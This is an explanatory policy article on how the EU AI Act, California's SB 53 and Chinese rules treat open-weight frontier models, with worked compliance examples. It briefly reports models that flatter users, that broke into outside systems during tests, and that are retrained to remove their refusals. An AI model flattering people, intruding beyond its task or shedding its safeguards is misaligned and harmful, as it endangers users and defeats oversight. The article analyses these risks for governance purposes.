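# Open-weight frontier models under EU, Californian and Chinese AI rules

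## What open-weight models are and why their release is hard to regulate

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it behaves. A large language model, the kind behind ChatGPT, uses billions of them to work out which word should follow the text it receives. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without its developer's involvement. Companies in China, the United States and France now publish weights, and the best of these models are months behind the strongest commercial systems.

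The EU, California and China all have rules that affect open-weight releases. The EU's AI Act puts duties on the developers of general-purpose models but partly exempts some open-source models. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans. China has long regulated AI services offered to the public, and in October 2026 it also proposed to control the export of model weights. All three have to deal with the fact that nobody can recall a published model and anyone with a copy can change it.

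### Closed, open-weight and open-source models

Most of the strongest models are closed. The developer keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model and receive its answers. The developer can therefore watch for misuse, ban an account, quickly add a filter or withdraw the model.

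An open-weight release includes the model's weights and usually the code needed to run them. It often leaves out the training data and training code, so outsiders can use and alter the model but cannot rebuild it or check what went into it. A fully open-source release also includes the training data and code, under a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share all of it. People often call both kinds "open source". Licences also vary among open-weight models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists the weights of the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-5 as unrestricted and those of Kimi K2 Thinking and Google's Gemma 4 31B as restricted in use, although anyone can download all four. In the EU, whether a developer is exempt from some duties depends partly on the licence.

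Stopping the release of a model's weights means losing the benefits of release. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government, lists some of these benefits in its July 2026 analysis *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* A firm can run the model on its own machines without sending data back to the developer, adapt it to its own task, pay only for the computing, and rely on a version that nobody will change or retire. Some safety research is also impossible without the weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that keeping certain models closed could hold back open science or concentrate a great deal of power in a few hands.

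### Why release is final

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares this case with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. People download it more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. If testers had found the same fault in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could have replaced its own copy with a better one, but the copies people had already downloaded would have kept working.

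The ability to alter a model makes this worse. Developers of closed models train them to refuse dangerous requests and use separate programs to screen requests and answers. Anyone running an open-weight model on their own machine can leave those programs off. Refusals come from the weights, and further training can remove them. Casper and colleagues report thousands of open-weight text models that people have retrained specifically to disable safeguards, and note that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. When AISI tested the hacking skills of recent open models, safeguards barely interfered. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the refusals did not last.

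One protection that might last longer is keeping dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. Two studies from 2025 that Casper and colleagues review cut models' knowledge of biological risks considerably in this way, but a third applied filtering to gpt-oss and found it ineffective. Developers publish too little about how much they filter for anyone to say exactly why the results differ. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make harmful alteration require substantial resources.

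Under most product law, an authority that finds a fault can order a recall or a repair, but with open weights it has nobody to give that order to. Also, when one company trains a model, another modifies it and a third redistributes it, often under different legal systems, a court may struggle to determine who caused any resulting harm.

### Training compute as a proxy for capability

Legislators who want to impose strict duties only on the most capable models need a way to identify them, and for open-weight models they need it before the weights are published. The EU and California both use training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Each operation is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", which brings extra safety duties. California's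 SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

Training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, is a proxy for how dangerous the model might be. The case for using it is that more compute has fairly predictably produced better models, and that the count is easy to police. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that developers can quantify compute, outsiders can detect it, suppliers can withhold it, and few companies make the necessary chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that compute should be the first trigger for regulation, ahead of capability tests, because a test finds only the dangers its designers thought of. A developer can also estimate compute before training starts, when no weights exist to publish.

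There are serious objections to regulating models by training compute. Better methods keep lowering the compute that a given ability requires, so models below a fixed threshold become more capable each year. The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". Developers can also make a model more capable when it is used, by letting it reason at length or try a problem many times. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), every existing threshold counts training compute but not this later compute. Open weights add another difficulty, because retraining a finished model typically takes less than 1% of the original compute. Someone who makes a published model more dangerous may therefore add little to its compute total.

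A model's design also affects how much compute its training takes. A "mixture of experts" model divides its weights into many blocks and uses only a few of them on any given piece of text. Training compute grows roughly with the number of weights in use multiplied by the amount of training text, so a developer can train a very large model with the compute of a much smaller one. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion weights and uses 22 billion at a time. Epoch AI estimates that training the July 2025 version took 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about half the EU's threshold. A model of the same size that used all its weights at every step would have needed almost eleven times as much compute for the same text, or about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, well over the threshold. That model would probably have been somewhat more capable, so the ratio overstates how much a compute count underrates mixture-of-experts models.

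A regulator who looked only at training compute would have singled out GPT-4 over the Qwen model, although GPT-4 is weaker. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, the Qwen model reaches 145.8 and GPT-4, as released in March 2023, reaches 126. Yet Epoch estimates that GPT-4's training took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, more than four times as much as the Qwen model's. Mixture of experts explains only part of how the Qwen model achieved a higher score with less compute. The model also benefited from two more years of improvements in methods, and it reasons before it answers. Other Chinese open-weight models from the turn of 2026, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, also fall below 10^25 FLOP on Epoch's estimates.

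### Who publishes strong weights, and how far they trail

Chinese companies publish the strongest open weights. In late 2026 the main ones are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models), Z.ai (GLM), Alibaba (Qwen) and the phone maker Xiaomi (MiMo). However, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* noted on 27 November that Alibaba offers its new Qwen 4 only through an API. The main European publisher is Mistral, in Paris. In the United States, OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025. Meta had kept its Muse Spark model closed since April 2026 but released an open version in October. The Indian Express' *Meta’s open-weight gambit points to AI’s changing global play* reported that this version scored below Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8 on a test of coding agents. Amazon released its open-weight model Ergo on 1 December.

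How far these models trail closed ones depends on the measure. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, put the average lag at about three months in October 2025 and at four months in May 2026. The four-month lag equals 8 points on Epoch's index, roughly the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The lag has been longer in hacking. AISI gave models 70 short security tasks, with five attempts at each, and found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as closed models from four months earlier. It also tested models on simulated company networks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. On these, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI therefore estimates a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. It considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer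 networks than short tasks and cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it cannot sustain a long plan. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks at its release, but still significantly behind the best closed American models.

Newer figures do not show the gap closing. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open model on Epoch's cyber index, GLM-5.3, was 6 to 7 months behind closed models. It scored 160, against 165 for Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability alarmed governments in April, and 171 for the current leaders. Some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

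*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag in general ability in days. For each open model, it counts the days from the release of the first public closed model with an equal score to the release of the open model's weights. The lag then grows daily until a better open model arrives. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind at release. The method understates the lag if closed developers had equally good models in private before selling them.

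Tom's Hardware suggests that the gap for Chinese models may now grow to nine months, because the United States has tightened Chinese developers' access to rented chips and American developers have made it harder to train a rival on their models' answers. This projection exceeds the 2026 measurements above, which range from about two to seven months.

AISI describes this interval as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to repair their systems before similar abilities are available without safeguards. Cost slows the spread a little, because the most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity, as *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) points out. Open models can still be useful to attackers, though. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each,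 from Firefox security fixes that had been published but not yet shipped to users. Few legislatures can pass a law in seven months, so a rule meant for a particular dangerous ability has to be in force before closed models acquire it.

### Before, at and after release

Before release, the developer holds the only copy of the weights, unless someone has stolen one, so a rule can still require almost anything, including notice of a large training run, filtered training data, protection against theft, and tests by outsiders. A model that behaves well as shipped may behave differently after someone else retrains it, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* holds that a worst-case assessment must cover the model after malicious retraining. Tests also need to happen before release if their results are to affect it. In July 2026, Moonshot had announced that it would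 release the weights of Kimi K3 at the end of the month, and AISI planned to run its usual cyber tests once they were out, when a bad result could no longer have stopped the release.

The law can set conditions on release, such as documentation, a particular licence, or the permit that China's proposed export controls would require. It can also favour releasing a model through an API first and publishing its weights later, which lets the developer see how people misuse the model while it can still decide to withhold the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes release tiers of this kind and would defer publication if a model fails concrete safety criteria.

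It is hard to choose a standard for judging the risk of a release. Many developers and experts consider "marginal risk", meaning how much a release adds to the danger that existing models and other technologies already pose. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) recounts that before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b, it found that the model did only 1.2 percentage points worse than one of its frontier closed models on a test of practical biological knowledge, but that other open models of the time did about as well. By the marginal standard, the release added little risk. However, each release raises the baseline for the next, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that small increases can add up to a substantial one.

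After a model's weights are released, regulators can act only on the people and companies that develop, host or use it. They can make the developer report incidents, or tell a hosting site to remove the files, which makes the model harder to find but doesn't affect copies already in private hands. They can also regulate companies that build services on the model. China's filing rules, for example, apply to a firm that offers the public a chatbot running on downloaded weights, but not to someone who runs the same weights privately at home.

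## The EU's open-source exemption and where it stops

A company that publishes a model's weights in the EU has duties under the AI Act even if it charges nothing. The Act applies to the "provider", meaning whoever develops a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Uploading weights to a public site for download in the EU counts as placing the model on the market, and the provider is the developer that uploads them, not the site that hosts them. The rules apply wherever the provider is based, including China and the United States.

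The open-source exemption relieves some providers of some of these duties, so a model's licence affects how much its developer has to document. The exemption does not remove the duty to assess and reduce a model's dangers, because the Act imposes that duty only on providers of systemic-risk models, and they cannot use the exemption.

Much of the detail comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

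### Which duties the exemption lifts

The Act defines a general-purpose model by its ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. Nobody can list all such tasks, so the Commission uses a rule of thumb. A model normally counts if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion weights takes roughly that much compute. Frontier open-weight models easily exceed this threshold, which is one hundredth of the systemic-risk threshold. A model that can only transcribe speech would not count even at 10^24 FLOP, because its task is too narrow.

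Article 53(1) gives every provider of a general-purpose model four duties:

- Under point (a), the provider must keep technical documentation of how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found. It must hand this over on request to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, or to national authorities. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the model's architecture, training data, computing resources and energy use among the contents.
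- Under point (b), it must give companies that build the model into their own products enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do.
- Under point (c), it must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting the wishes of rights holders who have opted out of having their work mined for data.
- Under point (d), it must publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content it used for training.

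Article 54 also requires providers based outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU before they place a model on the market.

Article 53(2) exempts providers of open-source models from points (a) and (b) of Article 53(1), and Article 54(6) exempts them from appointing a representative. The Commission reasons that publishing the weights, architecture and usage information already makes a model fairly transparent, and that open models help research and growth. Providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary, because published weights reveal little about what the developer trained on or whether it respected copyright. Article 53(3) also still requires them to cooperate with the authorities.

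The relief from appointing a representative could matter more than it seems, because without one the AI Office has to deal with a developer in Hangzhou or Beijing directly. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the amended Act, lists the representative's tasks. It must check that the provider has met its duties, keep the technical documentation for ten years after release, and answer the AI Office's questions. If it has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. The AI Office can still question a developer that has no representative. In October 2026, Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies about their safety and security measures, and that it had also sent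 requests to Chinese companies.

### Which releases count as open-source

To qualify, a developer must release the model under a licence that lets anyone obtain, use and modify it, and pass it on with or without changes. If the licence withholds any of these rights, the developer loses the whole exemption. The European Commission applies this to common licence terms as follows.

| Term in the licence or release | Compatible with the exemption? |
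|---|---|
| Users must credit the developer and keep its copyright notice | Yes |
| Anyone who distributes an altered version must use the same or comparable terms | Yes |
| Users must verify their identity for security reasons | Yes, if the check does not unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin |
| No use in areas that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights | Yes, if the ban is proportionate and rests on objective, non-discriminatory criteria |
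| Non-commercial or research use only | No |
| No redistribution of the model or its components | No |
| Companies above a certain number of monthly users need an extra licence | No |
| Certain uses need a separate commercial licence | No |

The permission for safety terms fits poorly with the rest of the guidelines, which allow no restrictions on use apart from attribution and share-alike terms. Developers can therefore ban the use of their models for cyberattacks or weapons without losing the exemption. Such a ban gives the developer grounds to sue but does little to stop misuse, since somebody planning a cyberattack is unlikely to worry about breaching a copyright licence.

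The developer also must not make money from access to the model. The Commission interprets this broadly to include licences that are free for academics but not for businesses, compulsory paid support, and making the model available only on the developer's own website, where users have to pay or see advertisements. It also includes collecting users' personal data, unless the developer does so strictly for the model's security. Optional paid services and premium versions with extra features don't count. This leaves room for the usual business model of open-weight developers, who publish a model's weights and also sell access to it through an API.

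Finally, the developer must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. The usage information must at least cover the kinds of input and output the model handles, its capabilities and limitations, and the technical means for building it into a product. The developer can keep the training data and training code secret and the model can still qualify. A model released under a research-only licence does not qualify, even if its developer publishes everything. The AI Act's "open-source" model is closer to an open-weight model with a permissive licence than to what many programmers would call open source.

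### How a model becomes a systemic-risk model

The exemption ends when a model is classified as posing systemic risk. Under Article 51, this happens if the model has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer of an open model must then meet the same documentation and EU representative requirements as other developers. It also takes on extra duties, including evaluating the model, reducing its risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model against cyberattacks.

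A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the 10^25 FLOP threshold or of learning that it will. Developers plan and reserve their computing power in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run and to notify it then if the estimate exceeds the threshold. The estimate can be off by up to 30%. The Commission should therefore hear of an open-weight model above the threshold well before its release.

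The compute total includes the main training run, later fine-tuning, and generating private training data. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten has to count the compute for all 100. It doesn't have to count evaluations or failed experiments. If it transfers a larger model's abilities to a smaller one, a technique called distillation, it doesn't have to count the larger model's training either, so much of the smaller model's ability can come from compute that isn't in its total.

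The Commission also treats everything a developer builds on the same main training run as a single model, even after release. Developers of open-weight models often publish several versions from the same starting point, each with more training than the last. The total training compute can therefore cross 10^25 FLOP after the first version's weights are public, and the developer would then have to notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties.

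A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model is an exception, but it must supply evidence, such as benchmark results, that the model does not match the most advanced ones. The Commission won't accept safeguards as a reason to exclude a highly capable model from the classification. The extra duties apply until the Commission tells the provider that it accepts the argument. The provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially.

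The developer of an open-weight model might have a good argument that its model lacks high-impact capabilities. The Commission has said that the threshold for these capabilities rises as the best models improve, and the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by several months. On a literal reading, a model that trails the leaders does not match them. The Commission could answer that a model need only be "amongst" the most advanced, the word used in its guidelines. The guidelines give no figure for how far behind a model must be to fall outside that group. If the Commission accepted a lag of a few months, it would free developers from safety duties for some of the models that are hardest to control after release. I think a lag alone should not be enough, since the concern is what a model can do, not its rank.

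Under Article 52(4), the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic-risk model, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. This allows it to cover efficient models that reach high capabilities with little compute, but for open weights designation may come too late. A provider below the threshold does not have to notify anyone, so the Commission may first learn what a model can do when the weights are already public. The extra duties then begin only when the Commission informs the provider of its decision. A designated provider can ask for a reassessment after six months at the earliest.

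If a model crosses the threshold and its provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model anyway. The duties then apply retroactively from when the model crossed the threshold, and the provider risks a fine.

### When someone who modifies a model becomes a provider

The European Commission considers someone who retrains an open-weight model to be a provider, with a provider's duties for the modified model, only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication, it asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The threshold is relative because the same change takes more compute on a larger model. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach it.

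A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and training summary cover only the data it added. But if the original was a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes the modified version is one too. The modifier then has to notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties.

Retraining typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, so someone who removes a systemic-risk model's refusals may make it considerably more dangerous while staying far below the one-third threshold for becoming a provider. That threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could still argue that the change significantly altered the model's systemic risk. But according to its FAQ, developers become providers specifically when they exceed one third, so a modifier who stays below that would have a strong defence.

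Responsibility for small modifications therefore falls mainly on the original provider. The Commission justifies the one-third rule partly by arguing that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how larger modifications will change the risk. This implies that the provider can foresee the effects of smaller ones, including the removal of safeguards, and should consider them in its own risk assessment. That only helps with systemic-risk models, because below the threshold the original provider owes no such assessment either.

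If a modifier cannot find out or estimate how much compute the original model took, the Commission replaces that figure with a legal threshold. The modifier then becomes a provider if it uses more than one third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) on a systemic-risk model, or more than one third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) on any other general-purpose model. The second limit is very low. If a model took 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, a modifier that knew this could use one third of that figure, about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, without becoming a provider. A modifier that could not find out would reach the limit with one fiftieth as much, so even retraining with 1% of the original compute would exceed it. The open-source exemption does not require developers to publish their compute, although outsiders can often estimate it from the architecture and the amount of training text.

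### Licences that exclude the EU

A developer that tries to keep its model off the EU market can still fall under the AI Act. If it supplies the model to a company outside the EU, and that company sells a product containing the model in Europe, the Commission treats the model as being on the EU market and the original developer as normally its provider. The company selling the product becomes the model's provider instead only if the developer has clearly and unequivocally ruled out the model's distribution and use in the EU, including its use in products meant for Europe.

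This arrangement keeps someone responsible, but that party is not well placed to carry out the duties. A company that downloaded the weights may not know what text the developer trained on, so it would struggle to write a training summary or show that the developer respected copyright. An exclusion in a licence makes using the files in Europe a breach of the licence, but it does not prevent anyone there from downloading them.

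Meta's Llama 4 shows how hard it is to exclude the EU completely. In April 2025, Meta published the weights of two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, both of which are multimodal, meaning they handle images as well as text. The use policy in the Llama 4 Community License Agreement withholds the licence for multimodal models from individuals living in the EU and companies with their main place of business there. However, the policy lets people in the EU use products that others have built on these models, so an American company could put Llama 4 in an app and offer it to Europeans without breaching this restriction.

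Meta's licence excludes European developers but not the European market. That probably isn't a clear and unequivocal exclusion under the Commission's test, and Meta would remain the provider once an app built on the model reached the EU. The licence would not qualify Meta for the open-source exemption either, because it excludes people based on where they live and requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for a separate licence. Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act.

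### What changed in 2026

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026, left the rules for open-weight models almost unchanged. In Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act, the presumption in Article 51(2) and the exemptions in Articles 53(2) and 54(6) have the same wording that the Commission quoted in its 2025 guidelines. The compute threshold is still 10^25 FLOP.

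Providers can show that they meet their duties by following the Code of Practice, which is voluntary. The amendment removed the Commission's power to formally approve such a code and give it general validity across the EU. According to the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formal approval was not strictly necessary because the codes have limited legal effect. Providers can still rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

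The Omnibus also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. Providers have until 2 December 2026 to comply. Article 2(12) exempts many open-source AI systems (products built around a model, such as image generators) from the Act. That exemption does not cover banned practices, so the ban also applies to openly published image generators.

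The ban covers systems intended to produce such images and systems that foreseeably produce them because their providers have not taken reasonable precautions. Providers have to consider how people might get around those precautions "without significant technical modification". It is unclear whether that includes retraining an open model to remove its safeguards. If someone gets around the precautions, the provider has to take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system, and the legislators mention open-source releases as an example. They seem to accept that a provider can do less about copies it no longer controls.

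The Commission's guidelines do not appear to have changed since the version of 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm update from July 2026, dates them April 2026 in one place and July 2026 in another. These dates are probably a mistake, because the rules it describes, including the 10^23 FLOP threshold, match the 2025 version.

### A worked example

Suppose a company in Singapore trains a language model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP. It publishes the weights, the architecture and a usage guide for free, under a licence that requires only attribution. The model counts as general-purpose because its compute is 50 times the 10^23 threshold, but its compute is half the systemic-risk threshold. The company needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the model's training content, but no technical documentation for the authorities, information pack for other companies or EU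 representative. Unless the Commission designates the model as a systemic risk, the company doesn't have to notify anyone before release or test whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

If the company changed the licence to allow only non-commercial use, it would lose the exemption. It would have to provide the documentation and appoint a representative, but it still wouldn't have to assess the model's dangers. If it instead kept the permissive licence and later used another 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train the same model, the total would reach 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. It would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of realising this would happen.

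Now suppose the company had used 2 × 10^25 FLOP from the start. That is twice the threshold, so its estimate would be above the threshold even with the maximum permitted error of 30%. The company should have known this when it planned the training run, and it would have had to notify the Commission within two weeks. The licence would no longer exempt it from any duties, so it would have to meet all four Article 53 duties, appoint an EU representative, and assess and reduce the model's systemic risks. It could argue that the model falls well short of the most advanced ones, but it would have to meet these duties while it waited for an answer.

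A firm in Germany then downloads the larger model and fine-tunes it on legal documents, using 2 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1% of the original compute. The limit is one third of the original compute, about 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP, so the firm doesn't become a provider of the model. The same would be true if it had used that compute to remove the model's refusals. If it had used 7 × 10^24 FLOP, it would have become the provider of a new systemic-risk model and would have had to notify the Commission.

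The result can change if the Singaporean company keeps its compute secret. Suppose the German firm uses 4 × 10^24 FLOP, one fifth of the original compute. This is below the limit if the firm knows the original figure. If the firm neither knows the figure nor can estimate it, the limit falls to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP and the same change makes the firm a provider.

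## What the EU can require before and after a systemic-risk model is released

A developer that puts a systemic-risk model on the EU market must meet the duties in Article 55 of the AI Act, whatever the model's licence and whether people use it through an API or download it. Once a developer has published a model's weights, however, it cannot change the copies people already have, so most of what Article 55 can achieve for an open-weight model has to happen before release.

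The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model, require the developer to take it off the market and impose fines. Its ability to stop a dangerous open-weight release depends largely on how early it learns of the release and how quickly it acts.

### Article 55 once the weights are public

Article 55(1) gives the provider of a systemic-risk model four duties:

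- Under point (a), it must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods. These include adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harmful things.
- Under point (b), it must assess and reduce the systemic risks that could come from developing, releasing or using the model.
- Under point (c), it must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible remedies.
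- Under point (d), it must protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattacks.

Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* lists the large-scale harms that the Commission says developers must address: disasters involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, AI that escapes human control, cyberattacks, manipulation of people and risks to fundamental rights.

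Developers of open-weight models can meet the evaluation duty more fully than any other, because they can test a model before release and keep testing their own copy afterwards. But they have more to test for, since they also have to consider what users could do with the model after altering it. The Code of Practice asks developers to try as hard to bring out dangerous abilities as a realistic attacker would.

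Reducing risk gets much harder after release. The developer of an open-weight model could publish a safer version, stop offering the old one and give hosting companies a filter to run alongside the model, but anyone who already had the old version could keep using it without the filter.

Incident reporting works best when the developer can see what its model is doing. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. The companies could work out what had happened because they were running the tests themselves. If a criminal runs an open-weight model on a private server, the developer has no records of what the model did. The Code gives signatories two days to make a first report once they learn that their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.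 The developer of an open-weight model may never learn of the incident, in which case the deadline never starts. Signatories are supposed to look for incidents in sources such as media reports and research papers, and to make it easy for users and other companies to report them, but these measures help only when somebody has identified the model.

The cybersecurity duty mostly protects weights from theft, so it has little left to protect once the developer has published them.

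### Early notice of open releases

Recital 112 of the AI Act states that early notice of a systemic-risk model is especially important when its developer plans to release it as open-source, because compliance measures may be harder to carry out after release. Recitals explain a law's purpose and help courts interpret it, but they don't create duties of their own. Developers of open models therefore have the same two weeks to notify the Commission as other developers, and the Act doesn't require them to wait for an answer before they publish.

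How much warning the Commission gets depends on how the developer trains the model. Suppose a company decides on 1 January to train a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and publishes the weights on 1 July. It must notify the Commission by 15 January, which leaves five and a half months for questions and tests.

Suppose another company already has a model that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP. On 1 June it decides to train the model for another week, which will bring the total to 1.1 × 10^25, and it publishes the weights on 10 June. Its notification is due by 15 June, five days after release. The company would still have to evaluate the model and reduce its risks before release, because the Article 55 duties apply once the model crosses the threshold. But it could release the model before telling the Commission about it and still meet the notification deadline.

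### The release decision in the Code of Practice

Developers can show that they meet Article 55 by following the Code of Practice, which has a Safety and Security chapter for systemic-risk models. They can also show compliance in other ways, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. Most of the relevant developers have signed the Code, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. But Meta refused to sign in July 2025, and the first list of signatories that August included no major Chinese developer. Unless they have joined since, the companies that publish the strongest open weights have to convince the AI Office by other means that they meet Article 55.

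A signatory first writes a framework that explains how it will decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. For each kind of risk, it normally defines tiers according to what a model can do, such as giving a beginner substantial help in making a known biological weapon. The signatory then tests the model, works out which tier it has reached, and judges whether the safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable. It must leave a safety margin, because tests can miss an ability, the model may become more capable later, and users may get around the safeguards.

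The developer may release, use or keep developing the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must take the necessary steps, such as adding safeguards, limiting the release or keeping the model off the market, and then assess the model again.

How a developer distributes its model affects this judgement. The developer must take its release plans into account when choosing safeguards, which have to withstand attacks, including attempts to remove them by retraining. A model could therefore pass if offered through an API but fail if offered as a download. The Code's examples of safeguards include not publishing the weights at first and widening access in stages.

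The Code also lets developers skip some steps, including tests by independent outside evaluators, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Normally, the reference model must already have been through the full process and the AI Office must have the report on it. The developer must also know the reference model well and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The new model must not score noticeably higher on relevant benchmarks, create new ways for harm to happen, or differ in its design, safeguards or conditions of use in ways likely to raise the risk.

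This allowance helps companies that release many small variants of the same model. It shouldn't let a developer use a closed model as the reference for an open one, because publishing the weights removes safeguards and allows retraining. An earlier open-weight model could serve as the reference, but only if the new model is no more capable in the areas that matter. The comparison relies on light benchmarks, which may miss a new dangerous ability.

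### Whether a signatory could publish dangerous weights

A signatory that knew its model was dangerous could not publish the weights and honestly claim to comply with the Code. Suppose its tests show that the model can guide a beginner through making a nerve agent. If the developer offered the model only through an API, refusals, filters and account bans might make the risk acceptable. These safeguards would not reliably protect a published model, so the developer would have to make the model much less capable of giving such help, perhaps by filtering its training data, or keep the weights private.

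The Code leaves more room to a developer that sincerely believes the risk is acceptable. Each signatory defines its own risk tiers and justifies them to the AI Office, and the Code sets no common maximum level of risk. Two companies with equally capable models could therefore reach opposite decisions while both follow the Code. One might argue that similar open-weight models already exist and that its own adds little danger. The Commission can challenge a framework it finds too lax, but it would need to do so before the developer relied on that framework to publish weights.

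A developer can also follow every step and still misjudge a model's risk. Its testers may miss an ability that someone else finds a month later, or new software may let the model do things it could not do at release. The Code then expects the developer to update its report and bring the risk back to an acceptable level. This is realistic for a closed model, but a developer that complied when it released an open model may have no effective way to comply afterwards.

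A signatory does not need the AI Office's approval to release a model, but it must send the Office a report, including its reasons for going ahead, by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office accepts that the signatory is acting in good faith, the signatory can send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. This arrangement is reasonable for a service the developer can switch off, but with open weights, people may have been downloading the model for three weeks before the AI Office reads the full report.

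Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, argues that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market (*KI-Angriffe*, dpa report in Rhein-Zeitung, 2026). The Code follows the same principle, but it offers less protection against a company that wrongly considers its system safe.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

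The Commission's powers differ in how useful they are before and after a developer publishes the weights.

| Power | Before the weights are public | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for documents and information (Article 91) | Can bring out test results while the developer can still act on them | Can show what the developer knew and did |
| Evaluate the model (Article 92) | Needs access that only the developer can give | Can work from a downloaded copy, though unreleased versions and internal records still have to come from the developer |
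| Ask for measures to reduce risk (Article 93) | Can lead to more safeguards, more tests or a delay | Affects new versions and the developer's own services |
| Ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93) | Can keep the files off the EU market | Can remove the developer's own uploads, but not other people's copies |
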